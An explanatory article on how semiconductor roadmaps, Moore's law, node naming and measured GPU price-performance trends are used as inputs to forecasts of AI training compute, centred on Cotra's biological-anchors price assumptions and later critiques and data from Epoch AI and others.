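# Semiconductor roadmaps and hardware trends in forecasts of AI compute

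## How hardware projections enter forecasts of AI compute

Training a large AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, which specialised chips do trillions of times a second for weeks or months. Many forecasts of AI progress start with an estimate of how many of these operations it would take to train a system of a given ability. The forecaster then estimates the year in which somebody could afford them. That year depends on how fast computing gets cheaper, a rate forecasters take from hardware projections.

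Forecasters focus on compute partly because they can measure it. Better data and algorithms also matter, but neither has an agreed unit. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay from a Stanford research programme on existential risks, gives this as a reason to study compute separately.

### From dollars to operations

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The basic identity is:

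training compute (FLOP) = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

Researchers also find better training methods, so that the same number of operations yields a more capable model. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, new methods halved the computation needed for a fixed result every 16 months, according to a study that *Transformative AI and Compute* cites. Forecasters add this as a multiplier:

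effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic progress

Here algorithmic progress means the number of base-year operations needed to match one operation in the forecast year. The researcher Ajeya Cotra used this form in a 2020 report on when "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact like the industrial revolution's, might become affordable.

People quote the middle factor in two ways. One is a chip's peak speed in FLOP/s (operations per second) divided by its purchase price, which anyone can work out from a data sheet and a price list. The other, which the identity requires, is the total FLOP per dollar over the chip's working life. This total equals the first figure multiplied by the number of seconds the chip will run and by its utilisation, the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves. Utilisation falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting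 for data from memory or from other chips. Cotra assumed a utilisation of about one third.

A hypothetical chip that costs $20,000, peaks at 10^15 FLOP/s and lasts four years offers 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. Four years is about 1.26 × 10^8 seconds, so at one-third utilisation the chip would deliver roughly 2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, excluding the costs of electricity, networking and buildings. Better software that raised utilisation to a half would increase this to about 3 × 10^18 on the same chip.

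Precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number, causes a similar problem. Formats range from FP32, which uses 32 bits, through FP16 down to FP4. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and take less time to move, so a chip performs more operations per second at lower precision, often about twice as many for each halving of the bits. A price series that uses FP32 throughout can therefore show a different growth rate for the same chips than one that switches to FP16 when AI developers did.

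### Doubling times

If price-performance doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year and 2^(n/T) over n years. A tenfold increase (one order of magnitude) takes about 3.3 × T years.

| Doubling time (years) | Growth per year | Years per factor of ten | Growth over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 59% | 5.0 | 100,000-fold |
| 2 | 41% | 6.6 | 5,800-fold |
| 2.5 | 32% | 8.3 | 1,000-fold |
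| 3.5 | 22% | 11.6 | 140-fold |
| 5 | 15% | 16.6 | 32-fold |

The one-year difference between doubling times of 2.5 and 3.5 years compounds into a sevenfold difference in total improvement after 25 years. A thousandfold improvement takes 25 years at the faster rate and 35 at the slower one.

Historical estimates of hardware progress differ at least this widely, depending on the period and the choice of benchmark. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a review of several price datasets, estimated that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold every four years over the preceding quarter century, a doubling time of 1.2 years. A later update to the review found tenfold growth every 10 to 16 years for about 2011 to 2017, a doubling time of 3 to 4.8 years.

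How much an error in T moves a forecast depends on the other two factors, because in the full identity the rates of doubling add up:

1/T(total) = 1/T(price) + 1/T(spending) + 1/T(algorithms)

If all three factors double every 2.5 years, effective compute grows a thousandfold in 8.3 years. If the price term instead doubles every 3.5 years, the same growth takes 9.2 years, less than a year longer. But spending on a single training run cannot outgrow the economy forever. *Transformative AI and Compute* cites estimates of up to 1% of US GDP as a ceiling. Once spending levels off, more of the remaining growth has to come from cheaper hardware. Hardware projections therefore matter most in forecasts that run for several decades, where they are also least certain.

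### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

For most of the history of the microchip, computing got cheaper because transistors, the switches that make up a chip, got smaller. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, wrote that the most economical number of components per chip had been doubling roughly every year, and he projected 65,000 components by 1975 (the passage is reproduced in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*). He later slowed the rate to a doubling every two years, as the Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts, and that is now the usual statement of Moore's law. The industry's 2001 roadmap instead gave 18 months. Over 25 years, a projection that doubles every 18 months ends up 18 times higher than one that doubles every 24.

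Moore's law concerns the number of transistors. It does not mention speed. What tied the two together was Dennard scaling, a set of design rules named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. Multiply every length in a transistor, and its voltage, by 0.7:

- The transistor takes up half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5).
- It switches about 1.4 times as fast.
- Its power use, which is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, falls by half (0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4 ≈ 0.5).

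A transistor that uses half the power in half the area produces the same heat per square millimetre. Each generation therefore offered twice as many transistors, each running 40% faster, without making the chip hotter.

This stopped working when engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step, because low-voltage transistors leak too much current when switched off. Sources differ slightly on the date. IEEE's *More Moore* (2020), a roadmap chapter on logic and memory chips, places Dennard scaling before the "130 nm" generation of the early 2000s, while processor data in *Transformative AI and Compute* show speed keeping up with transistor counts until about 2005. Designers then had to limit either the clock frequency or the number of transistors to keep chips from overheating. They chose to limit frequency and put several processor cores on each chip.

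This hurt AI less than most other computing, because training a neural network consists largely of matrix multiplications, which split into many small pieces that a chip can work on at the same time. Graphics processors (GPUs) are built to do many calculations in parallel, and the move from ordinary processors to GPUs raised performance on AI work much faster than growth in transistor counts alone would have.

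### The industry's roadmaps

To make smaller transistors, a chipmaker needs machines that print finer lines, materials that can hold those lines and instruments that can measure the result. It buys most of these from other companies, which have to start development years in advance. A semiconductor roadmap is a public document that helps these companies coordinate. It sets out the dimensions and other properties that each generation of chips will need over about the next 15 years.

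The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, coordinated the first national semiconductor roadmap in 1992. In 1998 it invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to take part, and the roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Volunteers in technical working groups wrote the chapters. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) counts 839 volunteers, a little over half from chipmakers and about a fifth from suppliers of equipment and materials.

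The roadmaps' tables held targets, which are not quite the same as forecasts. The contributors assumed that the cost of each function on a chip would keep falling by about 25% a year (a halving time of 2.4 years) and asked what the industry would have to develop to achieve this. A central committee set the headline figures partly for business reasons, to counter the working groups' caution. The dates marked when the first two companies would reach volume production, so they describe leading-edge chips rather than typical ones. A red cell meant that nobody knew how to manufacture what the target required, and contributors spoke of a "Red Brick Wall" ahead. The ITRS editors warned that treating every number as certain to come true "would be a serious mistake".

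Targets like these can help bring about what they describe. If toolmakers build and chipmakers design for the line width listed for 2007, the industry is more likely to reach it that year. The roadmaps seem to have been intended to work this way. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, Moore and his closest associates established them to set the direction and pace of innovation, because Intel relied on other firms for materials and equipment. Mollick (2006) writes that companies turn predictions from Moore's law into production goals, and that meeting those goals then counts as support for the law. He also doubts that the law's performance deserves the praise it gets.

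Some of the past accuracy of semiconductor roadmaps came from companies working to the plan, so a forecaster cannot assume the same accuracy if that cooperation weakens. The effect of cooperation was also only partial. Clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s, while the ITRS was in full operation, because coordination could not stop transistors from leaking current.

The 2015 edition of the ITRS was the last. IEEE, the international professional body for electrical engineers, launched its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), in May 2016. IEEE's own account, *What is the IRDS?*, says that smartphones had shifted attention from single components to whole systems, and that the roadmap had come to cover so much, from wireless links to devices that do not rely on moving electrons, that it needed a scientific host. Concentration in the industry probably mattered as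 well, since a shared public plan is less useful when there are few competitors. *The Node Is Nonsense*, by the journalist Samuel K. Moore, notes that by about 2020 only Intel, Samsung and TSMC were still pursuing the smallest logic transistors.

The IRDS keeps the 15-year horizon but devotes more space to systems and applications. IEEE describes it as "a set of predictions". Its ties to manufacturers look looser in places. The member list for the 2020 chapter on logic and memory includes people from TSMC, Samsung and IBM, but nobody from Intel. The newest edition on IEEE's *IRDS™ Roadmap* page is a 2025 update.

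### Node names

Chipmakers label each manufacturing generation, or node, with a length such as "3 nm". Until the mid-1990s the label matched both the gate length, which is the gap that current crosses inside a transistor, and the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one metal wire to the next. Then manufacturers began to shrink gates faster than wires, and the label stopped matching either one. Samuel Moore notes that transistors at the "130 nm" node had 70 nm gates, while Intel's "22 nm" chips of 2011 had 26 nm gates and a half-pitch of 40 nm.

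The IRDS editors have complained that companies now name each chip generation simply by taking 70% of the number in the previous name. Frazzoli (2020), in *Semiconductor industry now “barely in the 18 nm generation” according to IEEE*, reports that the "5 nm" chips of 2020 belonged to an 18 nm generation by the roadmap's older definition, because their closest wires were 36 nm apart. Current "3 nm" chips have gates of 16 to 18 nm and a wire spacing of about 23 nm, according to Laptop Mag's *Moore's law isn't dead*.

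The features on a "3 nm" chip are several times larger than three nanometres. Three nanometres is the width of about 15 silicon atoms, so a reader who takes the label literally will conclude that shrinking must stop almost at once. Shrinking does have physical limits, but forecasters cannot use node names to predict when it will reach them.

### Density, speed and price

People often use "Moore's law" to mean any of three projections: how many transistors fit in a given area, how fast a chip runs, or how much computation a dollar buys. ITRS's *More Moore* (2015) and its 2020 IEEE successor each gave separate per-generation targets for the three, and both assumed that a generation lasts two to three years.

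| Change per generation | ITRS, 2015 | IEEE, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating frequency | over 30% higher | over 15% higher |
| Energy per switching operation | over 50% lower | over 30% lower |
| Chip area for the same circuit | over 50% smaller | over 30% smaller |
| Cost of a processed wafer | under 25% higher | under 30% higher |
| Cost of the shrunken chip | 35–40% lower | 15% lower |

Every target became less ambitious between 2015 and 2020, and the cost target weakened most. Under the 2015 target, the manufacturing cost of a given circuit would halve in roughly three to five years, compared with about nine to thirteen under the 2020 target. The actual projections in the 2020 chapter also differ for density and speed. Chip area improves by an average of 28% per generation up to 2034, while clock frequency rises from 3.1 GHz in 2020 to 3.5 GHz in 2025, then falls to 2.9 GHz in 2034.

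None of these rows gives FLOP per dollar. FLOP per dollar can rise much faster than transistor cost falls, because designers can devote more of the chip to matrix arithmetic or move to lower precision. It can also rise more slowly, because buyers pay the seller's price rather than the manufacturing cost. Peak FLOP/s is an incomplete measure of performance because it leaves out memory and communication between chips. The *AI chips* page from the research group Epoch AI gives an index that includes these as well as computing capacity. By that index, worldwide capacity for running AI agents is growing 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity alone.

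Epoch AI also finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Much of that growth comes from customers buying more chips, so the figure combines the spending and price terms of the identity. A forecaster who used it as the growth rate of FLOP per dollar would count the growth in spending twice.

### Where the price term comes from

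Forecasters estimate FLOP per dollar from three kinds of evidence: expert judgement, measured prices, and roadmaps or models of physical limits. Expert judgement, as used in Cotra's report, means choosing a curve after weighing past trends, chip design and economics. It can include considerations that no dataset covers, but it is hard for other people to check. Measured prices are easier to check. Epoch AI keeps data on more than 180 AI chips, and anyone can fit a trend to such records, but the fit doesn't show when the trend will end. Roadmaps and models of physical limits help with that question, but their figures are mostly in nanometres, gigahertz and watts, which forecasters then have to convert into dollars. In practice, most AI forecasters extrapolate the price trend and use roadmaps only to check how long it can last.

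## Expert judgement: Cotra's 2020 forecast of computing prices

Cotra wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. She first made six estimates, by analogy with biology, of how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model with 2020 methods. One counts the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, and another counts the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution. The hypotheses she gave most weight assume a neural network roughly as powerful as the brain, and their median estimates run from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

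She then forecast the three factors of effective compute to estimate when somebody could afford such a training run. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she explained that she used this date as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI, which could come earlier or later. Her best-guess inputs gave a median of about 2050.

### The price curve

Three numbers define the price forecast:

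- 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025
- a price of computation that halves every 2.5 years
- a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per dollar for the period up to 2100

Cotra put price-performance at 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020. The figure of 4 × 10^17 is a projection from that estimate after two doublings.

Reaching the ceiling from there requires a 2.5-million-fold improvement, or about 21 doublings. With a doubling every 2.5 years, exponential growth would reach it around 2078. However, *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that Cotra used logistic curves, which grow exponentially at first and then flatten. On a logistic curve with these inputs, price-performance reaches half the ceiling in 2078 and comes within 1% of it in the mid-2090s. The total gain by 2100 is about six orders of magnitude, half as many as computing achieved in the 60 years before the forecast.

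### Why 2.5 years

Until the mid-2000s, a doubling time of one to two years described price-performance reasonably well. Between about 2008 and 2018 it was three to four years. Cotra chose a rate in between, and Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes her reasons:

- The recent trend is probably more informative than older data, and it fairly likely reflects diminishing returns in chip manufacturing.
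- The faster trend lasted much longer and survived more than one change of hardware technology. Cotra did not think it made sense to extend ten slow years over a period several times as long.
- A technical adviser told her that Nvidia's A100, a GPU released in 2020, was substantially more powerful than the V100 it replaced. This fitted a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5.

The A100 is weak evidence, because the gain from one chip to the next can be well above or below the average. The argument from the older trend is stronger over 50 years, but it holds only if some new technology replaces today's chips as they approach their limits.

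Cotra did not use the industry's roadmaps. She knew that semiconductor professionals publish detailed forecasts of hardware costs, but wrote that she had "neither read any of this literature nor interviewed any hardware experts". The price forecasts were the least robust in her report and the ones she considered "most likely to be knowably mistaken". Some of her other inputs were more uncertain in absolute terms, but she thought a modest amount of further research could improve the price estimate. She trusted her price forecasts more up to about 2040 than after it.

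### The 144-fold estimate

In an appendix, Cotra took a different approach, listing improvements that might arrive over the following 20 years or so. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises them.

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors (the traditional Moore's law gain) | 3 |
| Chips designed specifically for deep learning | 6 |
| Chipmakers spread research and development costs over a longer period | 2 |
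| Buyers spread the purchase price over a longer period | 2 |
| Economies of scale, more specialisation and closer optimisation | 2 |
| All five multiplied | 144 |

A 144-fold gain over 20 years is 7.2 doublings, or one about every 2.8 years. That is close to her headline rate, which gives a 256-fold gain over the same period.

The sixfold gain from specialised chips has two parts. Deep learning could switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which Cotra valued at a factor of two. The other factor of three would come from keeping memory closer to the arithmetic circuits, which would reduce the cost of moving data around the chip. She put this communication at 70–80% of the cost of a GPU. A factor of three looks slightly generous, because if the cost of communication fell to that of arithmetic, the total would fall only 1.7- to 2.5-fold.

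Transistors contribute very little. A threefold gain over 20 years is a doubling time of nearly 13 years, and even with the specialised designs included it is still 4.8 years. The remaining eightfold gain comes mostly from chips getting cheaper to make and own, which Cotra expected to happen because technical progress slows. When a design stays competitive for longer, its maker has more time to recover the development cost and its owner has less reason to replace it. Prices could therefore keep falling for a while after chips stopped improving. But these savings happen only once. Multiplying all five factors also assumes that, within about 20 years, chips first improve a good deal and then improve slowly enough for designs to last longer.

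The list also covers only the first part of the curve. A 144-fold gain from 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020 leads to 1.4 × 10^19 around 2040, and the ceiling is about 70,000 times higher. For the rest, Cotra relied on unforeseen improvements to silicon and a possible move to other kinds of hardware. She singled out optical computing, which uses light instead of electric current, because companies were already working on it. She thought three-dimensional circuits and quantum computing were further off.

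### The 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra raised her figure for 2025 from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Hadshar quotes three corrections to the 2020 starting point:

- **Reference chip.** Cotra had used the V100, which was already on its way out. The A100 offered two to three times as much computation per dollar.
- **Discounts.** She had used the V100's rental price of about $1 an hour, but large companies pay two to three times less.
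- **Utilisation.** By 2022 it seemed to have risen from the one third she had assumed to about half.

Taking 2.5 for each of the first two and 1.5 for the third gives a combined factor of 9.4. Cotra kept the 2.5-year halving time because she believed it had roughly held.

At that rate, a 9.4-fold correction equals eight years of progress, so a forecast with the right growth rate can still be off by that much if its starting point is wrong. Only the first correction was about hardware. Discounts depend on bargaining power and utilisation depends largely on software, and neither can keep growing for decades. For example, a company that already uses half of its chips' peak speed can at most double its output by using them better.

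Cotra also moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 that month, but the price correction was one of the smaller reasons. A larger one was that she now thought AI could be transformative if it automated most of AI research, whereas she had previously pictured a system that could do almost any remote job.

### Too fast and too certain

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett objected to both the rate and the precision of the price forecast. He cited an estimate by the research organisation Median Group that prices had halved about every 3.5 years over the previous decade, and pointed to a similar slowdown in the world's fastest supercomputers. He expected prices to keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly as chips approach physical limits. He gave only about a 20% chance that progress would speed up within 20 years and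 then keep that pace for another 30, and concluded that Cotra's hardware milestones were about 80% likely to be too optimistic. If prices halved every 3.5 years, the 21 halvings in her forecast would take until 2099.

A reader replied in the comments that specialised chips, better networking and shorter number formats could make the price of AI computation fall faster than the price of computing in general, perhaps for another ten years. Cotra counted this same gain as a factor of six. It is a good reason to expect fast progress in the 2020s, but it does little to support a 2.5-year halving time in the 2050s.

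Another commenter, who works in the chip industry, thought the long-run problem was the cost of factories. The price of a leading-edge plant doubles roughly every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. TSMC's Fab 18 opened in 2020 and cost $17 billion, so on these trends a single plant would cost as much as world GDP by about 2080, close to when Cotra's exponential reaches its ceiling. The commenter also cites McKinsey's figure of 13% annual growth in plant costs for 2001–2014, which would move the date past 2100. Somebody else pointed out that a more expensive plant makes more chips, so the cost per chip need not rise. But once the next plant costs more than investors can raise, chipmakers have to settle for smaller plants that produce less per dollar.

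Barnett's main complaint was about Cotra's treatment of uncertainty. She expressed the computation needed for training as a probability distribution more than 20 orders of magnitude wide, but used single numbers for prices, spending and algorithmic progress, so her final distribution of dates could not reflect any doubt about those numbers. She did run the model with other inputs. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (Grilo and Holm, 2022) reports medians of 2090 for her conservative case and 2040 for her aggressive one. These cases show that the inputs matter, but not how likely each case is, so they do not widen her best-guess distribution.

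Barnett was right about this, but it does not by itself favour later dates. If prices are as likely to halve every two years as every 3.5 years, both very early and very late dates become more likely. His distribution moved later because he also expected slower progress.

In *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander tried a 3.5-year halving time in Cotra's spreadsheet. At the same time, he cut the maximum spending on a training run from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, lowered economic growth, changed the weights on the six hypotheses and made algorithmic progress faster. Together, these changes moved the median from 2052 to about 2065. The test doesn't isolate the effect of prices, since faster algorithmic progress makes the date earlier and most of the other changes make it later. It suggests, however, that a one-year change in the halving time is not enough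 to overturn the forecast.

### Does the forecast depend on Moore's law?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made a more basic criticism in *On bio anchors*. According to Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model rests mostly on the assumption that Moore's law continues. If the price of computing keeps falling exponentially, any amount of it eventually becomes affordable, even enough to rerun evolution, so the biology adds little to the model.

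A rough calculation shows how much the forecast depends on computing prices. Cotra thought that an AI project might spend $100 billion on a final training run by 2040. At her original 2025 price, that would buy 4 × 10^28 FLOP, about 250 times too little for even the lowest of the neural-network medians. At her ceiling price, it would buy 10^35 FLOP. She capped algorithmic progress at between one and five orders of magnitude, depending on the hypothesis. Such progress could close that 250-fold gap without cheaper hardware, but it would fall far short of closing the gap to 10^38 FLOP.

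Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth first. He argued that if Moore's law holds for long enough, Cotra's model is still useful for calculating when a given amount of computation becomes affordable. He added that AI now seems on track to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption ended up mattering little.

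The meteor comparison is not quite fair to nostalgebraist, because a meteor strike is all-or-nothing, while Moore's law can slow gradually and shift the forecast date by varying amounts. However, Cotra did not assume that progress continues forever, since her curve has a ceiling. The criticism is strongest for the later part of her distribution, where dates depend on decades of falling hardware prices. It is much weaker if transformative AI arrives within the next few years, because most of the progress towards it will then have come from spending and better algorithms. Alexander accepts nostalgebraist's broader point that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses, but he thinks the guess that went wrong was the one about algorithmic progress.

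### The forecasting tournament

Cotra's forecast can be compared with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts on catastrophic risks and 80 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting competitions. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and could update their forecasts until the end of October. Three of the questions, on hardware prices, training costs and algorithmic efficiency, resemble inputs to Cotra's model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each one. Hadshar and the institute converted the answers into Cotra's units.

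| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 (2020 forecast) or 3.8 × 10^18 (2022 forecast), for 2025 | 7 × 10^17 (3.6 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18), for 2024 |
| Halving time of computing prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years (2.6 to 7.5) |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion, by 2025 | $35 million ($10 million to $70 million), by 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years (6.7 to 11.2) |
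| Halving time of computation needed for a fixed result | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years (1.5 to 3.4) |

With the superforecasters' medians as inputs, the model's median date moves from about 2050 to about 2090. The chance that the necessary computation is affordable by 2050 falls from 46% to 20%. The most aggressive inputs give a median of about 2065, and the most conservative give one after 2100.

Slower growth in spending accounts for more of the shift than any other input in the comparison, though the price halving time is also important. The superforecasters' numbers imply that the largest training run in 2040 would cost about $130 million, more than 700 times less than Cotra's $100 billion. Their price-performance for that year is only 2.4 times lower than in her original forecast, or 23 times lower than in her revised one.

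Some of the disagreement on prices comes from the wording of the questions. The tournament question covered the lowest retail price of a given amount of computing speed on a widely used processor. Cotra estimated what a large AI company would pay, with discounts, for chips suited to deep learning. Discounts by a factor of two to three account for about half of the gap between 7 × 10^17 and 3.8 × 10^18, measured in doublings. The tournament question also excluded gains specific to machine learning, such as lower precision, which Cotra included in her rate. Over the longer run, the two sides seem to have disagreed about whether something like optical computing would arrive in time to matter.

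The superforecasters were not wholly independent of Cotra. One team cited her report for the possibility of revolutionary hardware. In the same discussion, the team cited IEEE's *More Moore* roadmap, but only as evidence that Moore's law was faltering, not as a source of numbers.

The survey defined transformative AI as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. Asked directly, the superforecasters gave this a 3.75% chance of happening by 2070, while Cotra's model gives about 35% with their inputs. The 2090 date is therefore not their own prediction, and they evidently disagreed with much more of the model than its computing prices.

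Five of the eight superforecasters in one team based their price forecasts on an outdated Wikipedia article, and some predicted future prices that were worse than those already available. Hadshar inferred the 4.1-year halving time from the medians for 2024 and 2050, so an error in the 2024 median would also affect the halving time. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of actual price-performance was already outside the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024.

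## Measured prices: what a dollar of AI chips has bought

When Cotra chose a 2.5-year halving time in 2020, published measurements ranged from roughly 1.5 to 5 years. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) alone gave three rates. At the pace of the preceding years, a tenfold fall in price would take about 17 years for FP32 operations, 10 for FP16, and 5 for FP16 fused multiply-adds, which combine a multiplication and an addition in one step. These rates correspond to halving times of roughly 5, 3 and 1.5 years.

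Most of this spread probably comes from how designers divided up the chip. In 2017 Nvidia began to set aside part of its GPUs for Tensor Cores, circuits that do only fused multiply-adds. AI Impacts suspected that FP16 was "catching up" as designers gave it more of the chip, and that kind of gain ends when designers have no more space to give.

The estimate also depended on which prices were used. The price of FP32 performance fell tenfold in 12.5 years based on manufacturers' launch prices, but took 17 years to do so based on the prices shops and resellers later charged. The datasets start in different years, but that explains only part of the gap. Using peak speeds from data sheets does not seem to have caused the slow FP32 result, since an earlier AI Impacts analysis of benchmark scores found a doubling time of 3.7 years.

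Barnett quoted a halving time of 3.5 years from the Median Group's estimate, while Epoch AI lists the group's 2018 figure as 1.5 years. The group corrected its estimates after Epoch AI's researchers found problems in them.

### Epoch AI's 2022 study

Epoch AI merged the Median Group's data with a larger academic dataset to get a firmer number. Removing duplicates and chips from before 2006 left 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch's researchers fitted exponential trends to FP32 speed per dollar, and to FP16 speed where they had it.

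| GPUs | Number | Doubling time (years) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, FP32 | 470 | 2.46 | 2.24–2.72 |
| Used in machine learning, FP32 | 26 | 2.07 | 1.54–3.13 |
| Best value in each month, FP32 | 57 | 2.95 | 2.54–3.52 |
| All with FP16 data | 91 | 2.30 | 1.69–3.62 |

The best-value chips improved more slowly than the average, so the rest of the market was catching up with them. The machine-learning chips improved faster, but perhaps only because researchers switched from GPUs of middling value in the early years to some of the best value available by the end, which a laboratory can do only once. The interval for these 26 chips is also wide enough to include the overall rate.

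Epoch AI therefore preferred 2.5 years and considered anything below two or above three years implausible. This matched Cotra's rate, although hers included gains from lower precision, which the FP32 trend leaves out.

### Weighting chips by sales

A trend through 470 models gives a chip that hardly anyone bought the same weight as one that filled whole data centres. In 2026 Epoch AI published a series that corrects for this. It covers 24 AI chips over the 12 quarters from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter:

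performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

The fitted trend is 49% growth a year after inflation (90% interval 36% to 66%), or a doubling time of 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3). But growth was very uneven. The averages below follow from Epoch AI's sales and performance figures, on a scale where an H100 (Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024) at its 2025 price equals 1.

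| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell chips' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 0% |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 79% |

The average amount of compute bought per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives slower growth of 40% a year, a doubling time of about two years. Because the series is so short, the estimated growth rate depends a good deal on how one fits the trend.

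Epoch AI holds prices constant for every chip except the H100 and the closely related H200, so nearly all the growth comes from newer chips replacing older ones. The series would not show a shortage that raised the price of existing chips.

To compare chips that use different number formats, Epoch AI multiplies peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or twice as many on 8-bit numbers, gets the same score either way, so lower precision alone doesn't raise the score. This helps long-range forecasts, because Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds that formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and have little or no room to shrink further. But the measure understates what a developer gains from moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training.

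Profit margins also complicate the comparison. The price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large margin, whereas Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's in-house chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. On this basis Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much per dollar as an H100, but an outside customer would not get the full advantage. The effect on the average is small so far. The TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 made up about 5% of spending at the end of 2025, and leaving them out lowers that quarter's average by about 6%. The effect could grow, since Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the TPUs shipped by Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. If in-house chips keep gaining share, the average will rise even if no chip improves.

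The new series covers only one change of generation, which is a reason to hesitate before replacing a doubling time of 2.5 years with 1.7. Longer comparisons give mixed results. Nvidia's GB300, a 2025 Blackwell chip, offers 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016, a doubling time of 1.7 years, but only 3.7 times as much as an A100, a 2020 chip, bought in early 2023. Performance per dollar therefore rose nearly tenfold between 2016 and 2020, when Tensor Cores arrived, and less than fourfold over the next five years, doubling about every 2.6 years. Epoch AI's own overview, updated in November 2026, still puts the doubling time since the early 2010s at about 2.5 years and finds that Blackwell continues the trend.

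### Nvidia's data-centre GPUs

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, avoided the problem of obscure chips in another way. They studied only the 102 GPUs that Nvidia released for data centres between 2007 and 2025. These are their growth rates, with the per-dollar doubling times worked out from them:

| Measure | Growth per year | Growth per dollar per year | Doubling time per dollar (years) |
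|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62% | 41% | 2.0 |
| FP32 speed | 51% | 31% | 2.5 |
| Memory size | 23% | 9% | 8.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 8% | 9.2 |

Before adjusting for price, FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years and FP32 speed every 1.67 years. Launch prices doubled about every five years, so speed per dollar grew more slowly. Power use grew much more slowly than price, so speed per watt grew faster than speed per dollar. For the fastest GPU of each year, FP16 speed per watt doubled every 1.57 years.

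Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP32 performance per dollar grew at almost the same rate as the 30% a year that Epoch AI reported in studies from 2023 and 2024. For FP16, they found 41% a year, while Epoch AI again found 30%. They attribute the differences to Epoch AI's wider range of chips and its separate analysis of Tensor Cores. They combine ordinary cores and Tensor Cores into one series because both compete for the same space on a chip.

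Their choice is right for describing what buyers got but riskier for extrapolation, because FP16 hardware and then Tensor Cores gave a one-time increase in FP16 speed of roughly a factor of ten. Removing that factor from 18 years of growth lowers the annual growth in FP16 performance per dollar from 41% to roughly 24%, a doubling time of more than three years. Some other innovation may provide a similar gain. The price data are also thin, because Nvidia rarely publishes prices for these chips, and the researchers had to drop about a third of the GPUs from the per-dollar analysis.

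FP16 speed grew by about a third a year relative to memory bandwidth, which makes high utilisation harder to achieve. To keep a chip busy, software has to do more and more calculations with each number it fetches from memory. High-bandwidth memory is also the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI.

### Huang's law

Nvidia claims much faster progress. "Huang's law", named after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was originally that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, a doubling time of 1.1 years. Epoch AI found that this greatly overstated the trend in its 2022 data. In 2024 Nvidia presented a version in which AI performance rose a thousandfold in eight years, from 19 trillion operations a second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the Blackwell B200.

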